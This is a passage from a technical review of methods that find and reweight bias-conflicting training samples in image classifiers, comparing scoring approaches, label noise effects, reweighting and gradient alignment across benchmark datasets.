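It also matters which images the model copies first. Classifiers memorise the exceptions, because common samples produce little loss once the model has learnt the general pattern. Diffusion models may instead memorise common examples first. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings built from a hierarchy of rules, some rarer than others. The models reproduced strings made of common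 parts before those made of rare parts, even when every training string was unique, and the same pattern appeared with images. This is encouraging for Diffusing DeBias, but the analogy is loose. A landbird on water combines two common parts in a rare way, so it is unclear which kind of string it resembles more.

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) distinguishes what a diffusion model retains from what it generates. It added unusual images, such as coloured digits, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a diffusion model on them. The model could retain an added image from only a few copies, but the image did not appear among 100,000 generated samples until the training set contained about eight copies. An auxiliary model trained only on generated samples therefore cannot memorise a unique exception that the diffusion model retains but does not generate.

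Even in the worst case, where the Waterbirds generator only copies random training images of the requested class, the auxiliary model would never see about two thirds of the exceptions. Among 1,000 pictures per class, the generator would reproduce about 44 of the 184 landbirds on water and 33 of the 56 waterbirds on land, leaving 163 unseen. The auxiliary model could still memorise more than half of the waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and generating more pictures would raise that share. Searching the training set for close matches to each generated picture would show whether the generator copies images, but Ciranni and colleagues don't report such a search.

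## Does a high score mean a bias conflict, or only a hard or mislabelled sample?

Held-out scoring stops a model from memorising the sample it scores, but the score still measures only how low a probability the model gives the label. A high score has at least four possible causes. The table reuses the invented three-class example, where zeros are usually red, ones yellow and fours green.

| Reason | Image | Label | Model's preferred class | Score | Sensible treatment |
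|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias conflict | Neat green zero | Zero | Four | 0.953 | More weight |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Red zero so badly written that it resembles a one | Zero | One | 0.953 | Normal weight |
| Wrong label | Neat red zero | One | Zero | 0.953 | Correct or remove |
| Rare subtype | Red zero with a slash through it | Zero | Four | 0.953 | Keep, perhaps with more weight |

The model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.047 in every row, so no cut-off on the score can separate the four images. The two correctly labelled red zeros can score this high because auxiliary models also learn some shape. By Feldman's long-tail argument, the slashed zero is worth learning, but giving it extra weight does not help against the shortcut, because its colour agrees with its label.

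Difficulty matters most when exceptions are rare. Judging by the precision and recall that Zhao and colleagues report for the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, their method found about 2,310 of 2,500 exceptions at ρ = 95% and wrongly flagged about 89 aligned images. At ρ = 99.5%, it found 237 of 250 exceptions and wrongly flagged about 75 aligned images. Precision fell from 96.3% to 76.0%, although the number of false alarms hardly changed.

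### Two scores for each sample

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate difficulty from bias by giving each sample two scores. They first train a biased model f_s for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, with the loss-based weights described earlier. They then freeze it and train a second model, f_c, with the loss

ℓ(y, f_c(x) + log f_s(x))

Here f_s(x) is the biased model's probability vector and f_c(x) is the second model's logit vector. The second model learns mostly from images whose labels the biased model predicts poorly, as in the product of experts that Sanh and colleagues used.

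Each score is a model's average loss over its own training, a quantity that Ravikumar and colleagues use as a proxy for memorisation:

- spurious score: (1/T_s) Σ_t ℓ(y, f_s(x) at epoch t)
- core score: (1/T_c) Σ_t ℓ(y, f_c(x) at epoch t)

T_s and T_c are the numbers of epochs. The core score uses f_c alone, without adding log f_s. If the separation worked perfectly, Waterbirds images would score as follows.

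| Training image | Spurious score | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear landbird on water | High | Low |
| Landbird on land that is hard to recognise | Low | High |
| Landbird on land of a rare species | Low | High |
| Landbird on water that is hard to recognise | High | High |
| Clear landbird on land, labelled "waterbird" | High | High |

Two scores can distinguish an ordinary bias conflict from a hard aligned image, but not a wrong label from a hard exception or a rare species from a poor photograph.

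To check the separation, Fazla and Hashemi trained ordinary models on Waterbirds pictures that showed only the bird or only the background, and computed the models' average losses. The spurious score had a cosine similarity of 0.823 with the background-only losses and 0.568 with the bird-only losses. For a biased model trained with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, the similarities were 0.769 and 0.637, so Fazla and Hashemi's biased model relied more purely on the background.

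They also report a cosine similarity of 0.918 between the core score and the bird-only losses for the 100 images with the highest core scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity is high for any two lists of large positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2 would have a similarity of about 0.96. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because the spurious score was higher for bias-conflicting images while the core score was about the same in all groups.

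### Training on a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use the scores to choose a small training set. They cluster the samples by their loss curves under the biased model and fill the set first with random samples from the high-loss cluster. They fill any remaining places from the other cluster, usually with samples from across the whole range of core scores. They then train an ordinary network on this set, with the classes weighted equally.

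Fazla and Hashemi compare this with a standard difficulty score, EL2N, which is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). With two classes, EL2N equals √2 times the bias-conflict score, so the two rank samples identically. They compute EL2N after a tenth of normal training, so the comparison tests the ordinary bias-conflict score with early stopping.

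| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST, ρ = 99.5% | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| Random 10% | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.13 | 52.67 | 35.19 | 28.53 |
| 10% chosen by the two-part score | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |
| 10% chosen with true groups | 92.67 | 71.68 | 70.14 | 84.00 |

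UrbanCars-B contains city and country cars on matching or mismatched backgrounds. On this dataset and on MetaShift, choosing the samples with the highest EL2N scores was much worse than choosing samples at random.

The two failures may have different causes. MetaShift has 1,800 training images, 300 of them bias-conflicting, so the top 10% (180 images) could be almost entirely bias-conflicting. That would reverse the shortcut instead of removing it. This explanation fits the result for the top 20%, where worst-group accuracy was 77.55%, slightly above the two-part score's 76.85% at that size. UrbanCars-B has only 400 bias-conflicting images, so at least half of the 800 selected must be aligned, and hard aligned images are a more likely cause of the failure on that dataset.

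Fazla and Hashemi tested how much of the gain comes from the core score by using the true groups to find the exceptions and using the core score only to choose the aligned images. Compared with choosing the aligned images at random, this raised worst-group accuracy from 71.68% to 88.26% on Colored MNIST and from 84.00% to 85.20% on UrbanCars-B. On Waterbirds, accuracy was slightly lower with the core score, at 92.06% against 92.67%. The Waterbirds result therefore depends on finding the exceptions, and measuring how hard the images are contributes little.

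None of these experiments adds wrong labels. The method would probably select many mislabelled samples, since it samples at random from the high-loss cluster.

### What wrong labels do to the search

A clearly written red zero mislabelled "one" meets the definition of a bias-conflicting sample, because its colour predicts "zero". Its shape also predicts "zero", but a score from a colour-based model can't show that.

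Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added wrong labels to biased datasets. In one test, 1% of 54,000 Colored MNIST images were bias-conflicting, and each image had a 10% chance of getting a label drawn at random from the ten classes. This made about 4,860 labels (9%) wrong and left about 490 bias-conflicting images with correct labels. If a search perfectly identified the images whose colour and label disagree, about 91% of them would therefore be mislabelled.

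A classifier can learn almost nothing about shape from such a list. Among the list's zeros, about 49 would be labelled "zero", and each of the nine wrong labels would appear about 53 times. If the list is given more weight, the final classifier mainly learns that colour is unreliable, but not what to use instead.

| Unbiased accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting, 50% noise |
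|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.24 | 70.13 | 25.43 | 31.86 |
| Learning from Failure | 29.87 | 57.97 | 24.51 | 29.68 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.24 | 77.16 | 23.75 | 24.52 |
| Co-teaching | 41.89 | 76.64 | 25.14 | 26.84 |
| Ahn and Yun's method | 91.81 | 94.55 | 26.05 | 35.32 |

Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training in all four tests. Just Train Twice still helped on the digits, so wrong labels don't always cancel the benefit of extra weight. Random noise is also a mild case, because the errors follow no consistent pattern. If annotators systematically confused two classes, giving their mistakes extra weight could train the classifier to confuse the same classes.

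Removing the wrong labels first doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and Yun ran several noise-removal methods, including Co-teaching, on the biased data. Most removed nearly all of the wrong labels, but they also removed the exceptions, which have high losses too. When the true exceptions had 50 times the normal weight during training, the methods could remove the wrong labels and keep the exceptions. Ahn and Yun concluded that the exceptions need more weight before any noise removal, and that the score for finding them shouldn't use the label.

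### A score that ignores the label

Their score is the entropy of the biased model's prediction, which measures how undecided the model is:

H(x) = −Σ_k p(k | x) log p(k | x)

Their biased model trains on all the data for a few epochs and then only on samples with a low loss, much as in confident-picking. Its predictions should have low entropy for a red zero, whatever its label, and higher entropy for a green one. The final classifier trains on samples drawn with probability proportional to this entropy. It uses generalised cross-entropy, this time to limit the effect of wrong labels.

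| Image | Label | Score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat red zero | Zero | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Neat red zero | One (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Green zero, model undecided between zero and four | Zero | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Green zero, model sure that it is a four | Zero | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Untidy red zero | Zero | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The green zero whose prediction is uncertain is 2.8 times as likely to be in a batch as a neat red zero. Ahn and Yun can increase this ratio by dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the entropy. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to about 29.

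The fourth row shows a weakness of entropy. A model that used only colour would be as confident about a green zero as about a red one, so entropy couldn't separate them. The method needs a model that has learnt enough about shape to be less confident when shape and colour conflict, whereas the ordinary score works best with a model that has learnt nothing about shape. Making the auxiliary model more biased could therefore make entropy less useful. In Ahn and Yun's experiments, the model was less confident about images with this conflict, and entropy clearly separated the two kinds of image, whether or not their labels were correct.

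Entropy also doesn't separate hard samples from bias-conflicting ones, since the untidy red zero has the highest entropy in the table. This may be partly why the method gained over 50 points on the digits but less than one point on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same noise level.

### Self-influence

Another approach starts from a tool for finding wrong labels. Jung, Song and colleagues, in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, estimate how much a sample's own loss would rise if the model trained without it. The estimate is

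I(z) ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the loss on sample z with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. With a single parameter, this reduces to g²/H, so a gradient 15 times as large gives a self-influence 225 times as large. To save computation, Jung and colleagues use only the parameters of the last layer.

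A mislabelled image has high self-influence because no other sample supports its label. If a dog is labelled "cat" and the model trains without that picture, it learns from the other dogs to predict "dog". A bias-conflicting sample has more support, because a seagull in a desert still looks like other seagulls. A model that has learnt what seagulls look like can often classify it without having trained on it.

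This explains why self-influence from a fully trained model is a poor way to find bias conflicts. Jung and colleagues instead compute it after five epochs of training with generalised cross-entropy, when the model relies mostly on the shortcut. They then select as many top-ranked samples as there are true bias conflicts, so precision and recall are equal.

| Precision (%) | Fully trained model | Early biased model |
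|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 99.5% | 31.9 | 92.1 |
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 98% | 39.4 | 82.9 |
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 95% | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 99.5% | 63.3 | 38.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 98% | 20.2 | 50.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 95% | 42.2 | 60.5 |

The early model did better in five of the six cases. Requiring several models to agree raises precision further. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 99%, the 100 highest-ranked images per class from one model had a precision of 24.9%. Keeping only the images that three separately initialised models all selected reduced the set from 1,000 to 267 and raised precision to 68.2%. By these figures, this filter removed about 67 exceptions and 666 aligned images.

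Agreement among the three models filters out images that are hard for only one of them, but it wouldn't filter out wrong labels, to which all three should assign low probability. Jung and colleagues don't test data with both bias and wrong labels, so they haven't shown that their method, which borrows from noise detection, can separate bias-conflicting samples from mislabelled ones.

Their analysis suggests a way to try to tell exceptions from mislabelled samples. A sample whose self-influence is high early in training and low at the end is probably an exception that the model has learnt to recognise, while one whose self-influence stays high may be mislabelled. Memorisation would blur this distinction, because an exception also keeps a high self-influence if the model fits it only through its peculiar details.

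### When the data have no bias

A suspected bias may not exist, so it matters how well these methods work on unbiased data. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST with all ten colours equally common for every digit (ρ = 10%). Ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy, their method 96.8% and Learning from Failure 95.1%. Zhao and colleagues explain that, when there is no shortcut to learn, their method tends to treat hard samples as bias-conflicting and give them more weight.

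The harm is greater on photographs. Jung and colleagues varied the share of bias-aligned samples in Corrupted CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training with Learning from Failure and with their own method, which briefly fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network on samples the method selects.

| Aligned share | Ordinary training (%) | Learning from Failure (%) | Fine-tuning on selected samples (%) |
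|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59.5 | 59.8 | 62.8 |
| 70% | 65.6 | 60.6 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 71.3 | 60.4 | 70.6 |
| 30% | 74.9 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| 10% (no bias) | 76.0 | 63.4 | 73.6 |

Learning from Failure leaves accuracy roughly unchanged when 80% of samples are aligned and lowers it by 12.6 points when there is no bias. Fine-tuning lowers it by only 2.4 points, probably because it starts from an ordinarily trained network and updates it for just 100 steps. When Jung and colleagues selected 2,000 samples per class instead of 100, the drop disappeared (76.1% accuracy), but choosing that number in advance requires knowing that the bias is weak.

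### Several biases at once

Using a single score also assumes that there is only one shortcut. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on the two-colour digits described earlier, where the left background colour matches the label in 99% of training images and the right background colour matches it in 95%.

| Accuracy (%) | Both colours match | Only the right misleads | Only the left misleads | Both mislead | Mean |
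|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 |
| DebiAN, a method for unknown biases | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100.0 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 24.3 | 77.5 |

The mean accuracy of 77.5% is weaker evidence than it seems for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that their method can manage several biases. In three of the four groups, at least one colour still indicates the right answer, so a classifier can do well with little knowledge of shape. Only the last group tests shape alone, and accuracy there is 24.3%, only about 14 points above the 10% expected from guessing.

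Fazla and Hashemi's extension of their early-training theorem to several shortcuts suggests why the score has trouble here. Each shortcut m has a strength β_m and an aligned share α_m. The margin of a sample falls at the start of training only if

Σ_conflicting β_m(2α_m − 1) > β_c + Σ_aligned β_m(2α_m − 1)

The left-hand sum covers the shortcuts that conflict with the sample's label, and the right-hand sum covers those that agree with it. Suppose the core strength β_c is 1 and both colours have strength 2. The left colour then contributes 1.96 and the right colour 1.80. If only the left colour conflicts with the label, the condition fails because 1.96 is less than 1 + 1.80. It also fails if only the right colour conflicts. The model's early margin is therefore positive for both kinds of sample, so neither would appear in a list of its mistakes.

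Only samples with two misleading colours meet the condition, since 3.76 is greater than 1. If the two colours vary independently, these samples make up 0.05% of the training set, or 30 of 60,000 images, about three per digit.

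## How accurate must the scores be to help the final classifier?

Zhao and colleagues turn each score into a yes-or-no decision with a cut-off τ, which they typically set to 0.8. Images that score at least τ are flagged, and the rest are not. The final classifier then trains with extra weight on the flagged images.

The cut-off is strict because aligned images vastly outnumber the exceptions, so even a low rate of false alarms would fill much of the flagged group with aligned images. Each false alarm would get extra weight and strengthen the shortcut, whereas a missed exception only loses weight. Zhao and colleagues therefore put precision first, but higher recall adds variety. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, the 1,200 exceptions cover 90 wrong combinations of digit and colour, about 13 images each, so a search that finds only a few dozen exceptions would miss many combinations. Final accuracy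 changed little for cut-offs (τ) around 0.8, but it dropped when τ was high enough to hurt recall or low enough to hurt precision.

### Reweighting, and why its benefit fades

Plain reweighting gives each flagged image a weight of 1 and each unflagged image a weight of

N_flagged / (γ · N_unflagged)

At γ = 1 the two groups have equal total weight, and a larger γ gives the flagged group a greater share. Zhao and colleagues use γ = 1.6 on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on the other two datasets, and report similar results for any γ between 1 and 2. If the flags are perfect, ρ = 98% and γ = 1.6, an aligned digit has a weight of 1,200/(1.6 × 58,800) = 0.0128, so an exception counts 78 times as much.

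Memorisation is also a problem in the final classifier. Even with true bias labels instead of scores, reweighting on Colored MNIST reached 87.9% unbiased accuracy at its best epoch but only 79.2% at the last. The classifier soon fitted the few heavily weighted exceptions, so their gradients shrank. The aligned images then dominated the updates despite their small weights, and the classifier gradually went back to relying on the shortcut. Changing γ did not reverse the decline.

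*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) had found the same pattern across a range of networks and datasets. Weights on the loss mattered early in training, but their effect faded as training continued. Weight decay and batch normalisation restored some of it, while dropout did not. *Importance Tempering* (2022) likewise describes reweighting as having little or no effect once a network fits all its training data. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports that subsampling the aligned images can still work in that case. On Colored MNIST, however, subsampling would leave 2,400 of the 60,000 images.

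### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment balances the two groups' gradients instead of their sizes. An image's gradient on the logits has an L1 norm of 2(1 − p), where p is now the final classifier's probability for the labelled class. For each batch, the method looks for a weight r on the unflagged images that makes their total gradient equal to the flagged images' total divided by γ:

r · 2 Σ_unflagged (1 − p) = (1/γ) · 2 Σ_flagged (1 − p)

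Solving for r gives

r = Σ_flagged (1 − p) / [γ · Σ_unflagged (1 − p)]

The forward pass already produces every p, so recomputing r for each batch takes almost no extra compute. All classes share one r because a batch rarely contains flagged images from every class.

Suppose a batch of 256 digits has 5 exceptions and 251 aligned images, all correctly sorted, and γ = 1.6. Midway through training, p might be 0.7 for the exceptions and 0.9 for the aligned images. The sum of 1 − p is then 1.5 for the exceptions and 25.1 for the aligned images, so r = 1.5/(1.6 × 25.1) = 0.037. The weighted pull of the aligned images is 0.037 × 25.1 = 0.94, against 1.5 for the exceptions. The table shows this batch over the course of training, with invented probabilities.

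| Moment | p, exceptions | p, aligned | Pull of exceptions | Pull of aligned images, plain reweighting | Pull of aligned images, gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Midway | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Late | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.064 | 0.003 |

Plain reweighting and gradient alignment have the same effect at the start of training, when every image has the same gradient. Late in training, the aligned images contribute almost 13 times as much to the gradient as the exceptions do under plain reweighting. Under gradient alignment, they still contribute less than the exceptions.

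Under gradient alignment, the final classifier can still memorise the exceptions, but the aligned images can't dominate training afterwards. The results fit this account, since most of the improvement is at the last epoch. All the figures below use true bias labels.

| Unbiased accuracy (%) | Reweighting, best epoch | Reweighting, last epoch | Gradient alignment, best epoch | Gradient alignment, last epoch |
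|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 98% | 87.9 | 79.2 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version, ρ = 98% | 48.9 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Biased Waterbirds | 86.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Biased CelebA | 90.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 91.8 |

Learning from Failure, which weights each image by its own losses, fell from 84.4% to 61.0% on Biased CelebA. Ordinary training ended at 71.0%.

### How many exceptions the search has to find

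To see how the search affects the final classifier, Zhao and colleagues scored the images in seven ways, chose cut-offs that gave similar precision, and trained the classifier with gradient alignment each time.

| Scoring method | Colored MNIST: precision (%) | Recall (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Biased CelebA: precision (%) | Recall (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | – | 73.6 | – | – | 77.4 |
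| Ordinary model | 90.9 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 77.8 | 1.5 | 78.9 |
| Ordinary model, early stopping | 96.4 | 2.2 | 58.9 | 79.2 | 20.6 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary model, averaged | 98.5 | 5.5 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 16.2 | 82.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 98.6 | 23.4 | 76.6 | 79.6 | 16.9 | 84.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, averaged | 98.9 | 45.7 | 86.3 | 79.3 | 27.3 | 86.2 |
| Confident-picking, averaged | 99.8 | 67.9 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 39.6 | 87.9 |
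| Confident-picking with a peer model, averaged | 99.9 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 89.1 |

With precision roughly fixed, final accuracy rises with recall on both datasets. On Colored MNIST, the search starts to help somewhere between 5.5% and 23.4% recall. The gains then shrink, and raising recall from 45.7% to 84.8% adds only 3.2 points of accuracy. On Biased CelebA, finding a fifth of the exceptions brings three quarters of the improvement from finding half.

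The first three scoring methods on Colored MNIST give worse results than training without scores, even though over 90% of the images they flag are exceptions. At 0.8% recall, the flagged group contains about 10 exceptions and one false alarm, and the other 1,190 exceptions are in the unflagged group. Ordinary training gives these missed exceptions full weight, and the network learns something about shape from their large gradients. Gradient alignment gives them weight r, which drops towards zero once the classifier has memorised the flagged images. About 95% of batches contain no flagged image, and for those the formula gives r = 0, so the missed exceptions contribute nothing.

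A test by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They left very few bias-conflicting digits in the training set and apparently used true bias labels for both methods.

| Bias-conflicting images (of 60,000) | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighting (%) | Gradient alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| 60 | 18.3 | 27.3 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 53.9 |

When a dataset contains only 30 exceptions, about three per digit, identifying them all is enough for gradient alignment to raise accuracy from 14.1% to 53.9%. In the searches above, it reached 58.9% with about 26 of 1,200 exceptions found. It reached 60.0% with all 60 exceptions in a dataset, and 62.7% when the search had found about 66 of 1,200. Its accuracy seems to depend mostly on how many exceptions it is given, and much less on how many others the dataset contains. Ordinary training benefits from those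 others, which is why it does so much better with 1,200 exceptions than with 30, but gradient alignment loses that benefit when the search misses most of them.

The few-samples test doesn't show that a search could find 30 images among 60,000. At a false-alarm rate of just 0.1%, the flagged group would contain two aligned images for every exception.

On Biased CelebA, even 1.5% recall did not hurt the classifier, although the 1.5-point gain over ordinary training is no larger than the variation between runs. This classifier starts from ImageNet features and separates only two classes, so it may need fewer examples, but Zhao and colleagues don't test this.

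Misidentifying a bias can also do harm in methods that don't weight samples. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested methods that remove a bias from the fixed features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, a plain classifier reached 38.7% worst-group accuracy. One method, PRISM, lowered this to 3.2% when a language model guessed the bias attributes. Supplying the correct attributes raised it only to 17.7%, so the removal step also damaged useful features.

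### When false alarms help

Just Train Twice seems to contradict the rule that precision comes first. It worked well on Waterbirds even though a little over half of its list was bias-aligned. When Liu and colleagues removed the largest aligned group, waterbirds on water, from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

The 100-fold repetition explains why. The approximate counts below follow from the published composition of the list.

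| Group | Original images | With the full list repeated | Without waterbirds on water in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 14,500 | 1,057 |

With the full list, 67% of the birds on water are waterbirds, down from 85% in the original data. Without the "false alarms", the share falls to 13%, which reverses the shortcut on water. How much precision helps therefore depends on how the second stage uses the list. Liu and colleagues tuned the number of copies to suit their list, and their classes were also unbalanced, unlike those of Zhao and colleagues.

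Mislabelled images on the list don't help the classifier, so *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) proposes removing outliers from the list before repeating the remaining images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds itself contains mislabelled images. It adds a harder test in which up to 60% of the labels in the minority groups are wrong, so the groups that most need extra weight also have the least reliable labels.

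Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, found that the same mistakes can hurt one training method and help another. They trained a classifier to predict the bias attribute, using a second dataset with different group proportions. An attribute whose link with the label changes between the two datasets is probably a shortcut. The table compares the resulting groups with those inferred from an ordinary model and with the true groups.

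| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Groups from an ordinary model | Han and Zou's groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 75.6 | 80.2 | 89.9 |
| Waterbirds, Mixup | 82.1 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 77.2 | 82.1 | 87.2 |
| CelebA, Mixup | 80.6 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

More accurate groups helped in every row, but only Mixup on CelebA matched the result with true groups. Mixup trains on blends of two images, here with the same label but different bias attributes. Most of the errors on CelebA were short-haired women classified as men. A method that resamples the "blond men" therefore repeats pictures of blond women, who are already common. In a blend, however, a short-haired woman may weaken the link between blond hair and long hair better than a long-haired man would.

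### Estimated labels against true ones

The next table shows how much accuracy gradient alignment loses when it uses Zhao and colleagues' scores in place of true bias labels.

| Dataset | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy with estimated labels (%) | Accuracy with true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 98% | 99.9 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version, ρ = 98% | 92.3 | 94.2 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
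| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version, ρ = 99.5% | 76.0 | 94.8 | 35.0 | 33.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version, ρ = 98% | 98.3 | 94.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Biased Waterbirds | 77.7 | 65.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| Biased CelebA | 79.1 | 50.0 | 89.5 | 92.3 |

(The 89.5% for Biased CelebA comes from the main experiments, and the 89.1% in the earlier table from the comparison of scoring methods.)

The search is much less accurate on Biased Waterbirds, where it misses a third of the exceptions, and on Biased CelebA, where it misses half. On both datasets, the estimated labels still bring just over 80% of the improvement that true labels bring. Low precision alone doesn't explain the remaining gap, because precision is just as low in the third row, where the estimated labels did as well as the true ones. Recall in that row is 94.8%, which suggests that missed exceptions matter more at this level of precision.

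The choice of second-stage method can matter more than having perfect labels. At the last epoch, gradient alignment with estimated labels beat plain reweighting with true labels by 9.7 points on Colored MNIST (88.9% against 79.2%), 6.7 on Biased Waterbirds and 4.6 on Biased CelebA. On standard Waterbirds, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% for reweighting with true groups, only 0.9 points above Just Train Twice (86.7%).

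When exceptions are rare, more accurate labels may improve the classifier only slightly. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 99.5%, gradient alignment reached only 32.8% accuracy even with true labels. Zhao and colleagues also trained the classifier to predict how far each picture had been rotated, a task that needs no labels and encourages the classifier to learn more varied features. Accuracy rose to 45.6% with true labels and 44.5% with estimated ones. The gain from adding this task was far larger than any difference between the two kinds of label.

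In a more recent method, worst-group accuracy is still much lower with estimated bias labels than with true ones. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 75.3% with random labels, 83.3% with estimated labels and 90.4% with true labels. Estimated labels therefore gave about half the improvement over random labels that true labels did. The paper also reports that the model may overfit minority groups that are sampled too often, so memorisation in the second stage is still a problem.

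### Training sets without exceptions

If every training image is bias-aligned, there are no exceptions to find or reweight. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in this situation. The table gives each method's accuracy on bias-conflicting test images.

| Training set with no exceptions | Ordinary training (%) | Learning from Failure (%) | Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble (%) | BiasEdit (%) |
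|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 91.3 |
| BFFHQ | 38.0 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| Waterbirds | 21.7 | 39.9 | 63.1 | 58.3 |

On the digits, the first three methods score far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the colour always matches a wrong digit. BiasEnsemble's 63.1% on Waterbirds is misleading, since its accuracy on bias-aligned test images fell to 48.4%, about what guessing would give. BiasEdit kept 91.5% accuracy on those images.

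BiasEdit creates the exceptions missing from the training data. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image, and the method picks the keyword most informative about each class, such as "water" for waterbirds. An image editor then changes either that attribute or the class, for example by turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman. The final classifier trains on both the original and edited images.

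The extra information comes from outside the dataset. If every zero is red and every red digit is a zero, the images and labels can't show whether the task is to recognise shape or colour. BiasEdit resolves this by excluding the keyword that names the class, so it relies on a person having given the class a meaningful name.

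## Can the settings be chosen without bias labels?

BiasEdit openly takes extra information from the class name, whereas methods that search for exceptions often get theirs less visibly, from the validation set used to choose their settings. These settings include the auxiliary model's stopping epoch, the confidence threshold η, the cut-off τ and the number of copies of each flagged sample. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy requires a label for the bias attribute of every validation sample. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) notes that Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and several related methods all depend on such labels.

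Pezeshki and colleagues list results for both methods with and without bias labels on the validation set, mostly from earlier papers.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, with validation labels | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Just Train Twice, without | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 |
| Learning from Failure, with validation labels | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
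| Learning from Failure, without | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary training, without | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice loses 33 points without the labels. Neither method then beats ordinary training on CelebA or MultiNLI.

### Best epoch and last epoch

Bias labels can also enter through the test set. Zhao and colleagues explain that recent studies have no unbiased validation set, so they report the epoch with the best result. Finding that epoch requires a test set with a known bias attribute. Zhao and colleagues follow this practice in their main comparison, but they call some of the resulting figures "excessively optimistic" and also report results from the last epoch.

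| Unbiased accuracy (%), best epoch → last epoch | Biased CelebA | Biased Waterbirds | Colored MNIST, ρ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4 → 71.0 | 77.1 → 75.7 | 85.7 → 85.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 84.4 → 61.0 | 80.4 → 76.9 | 88.2 → 78.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 89.5 → 87.4 | 86.1 → 85.5 | 92.1 → 91.8 |

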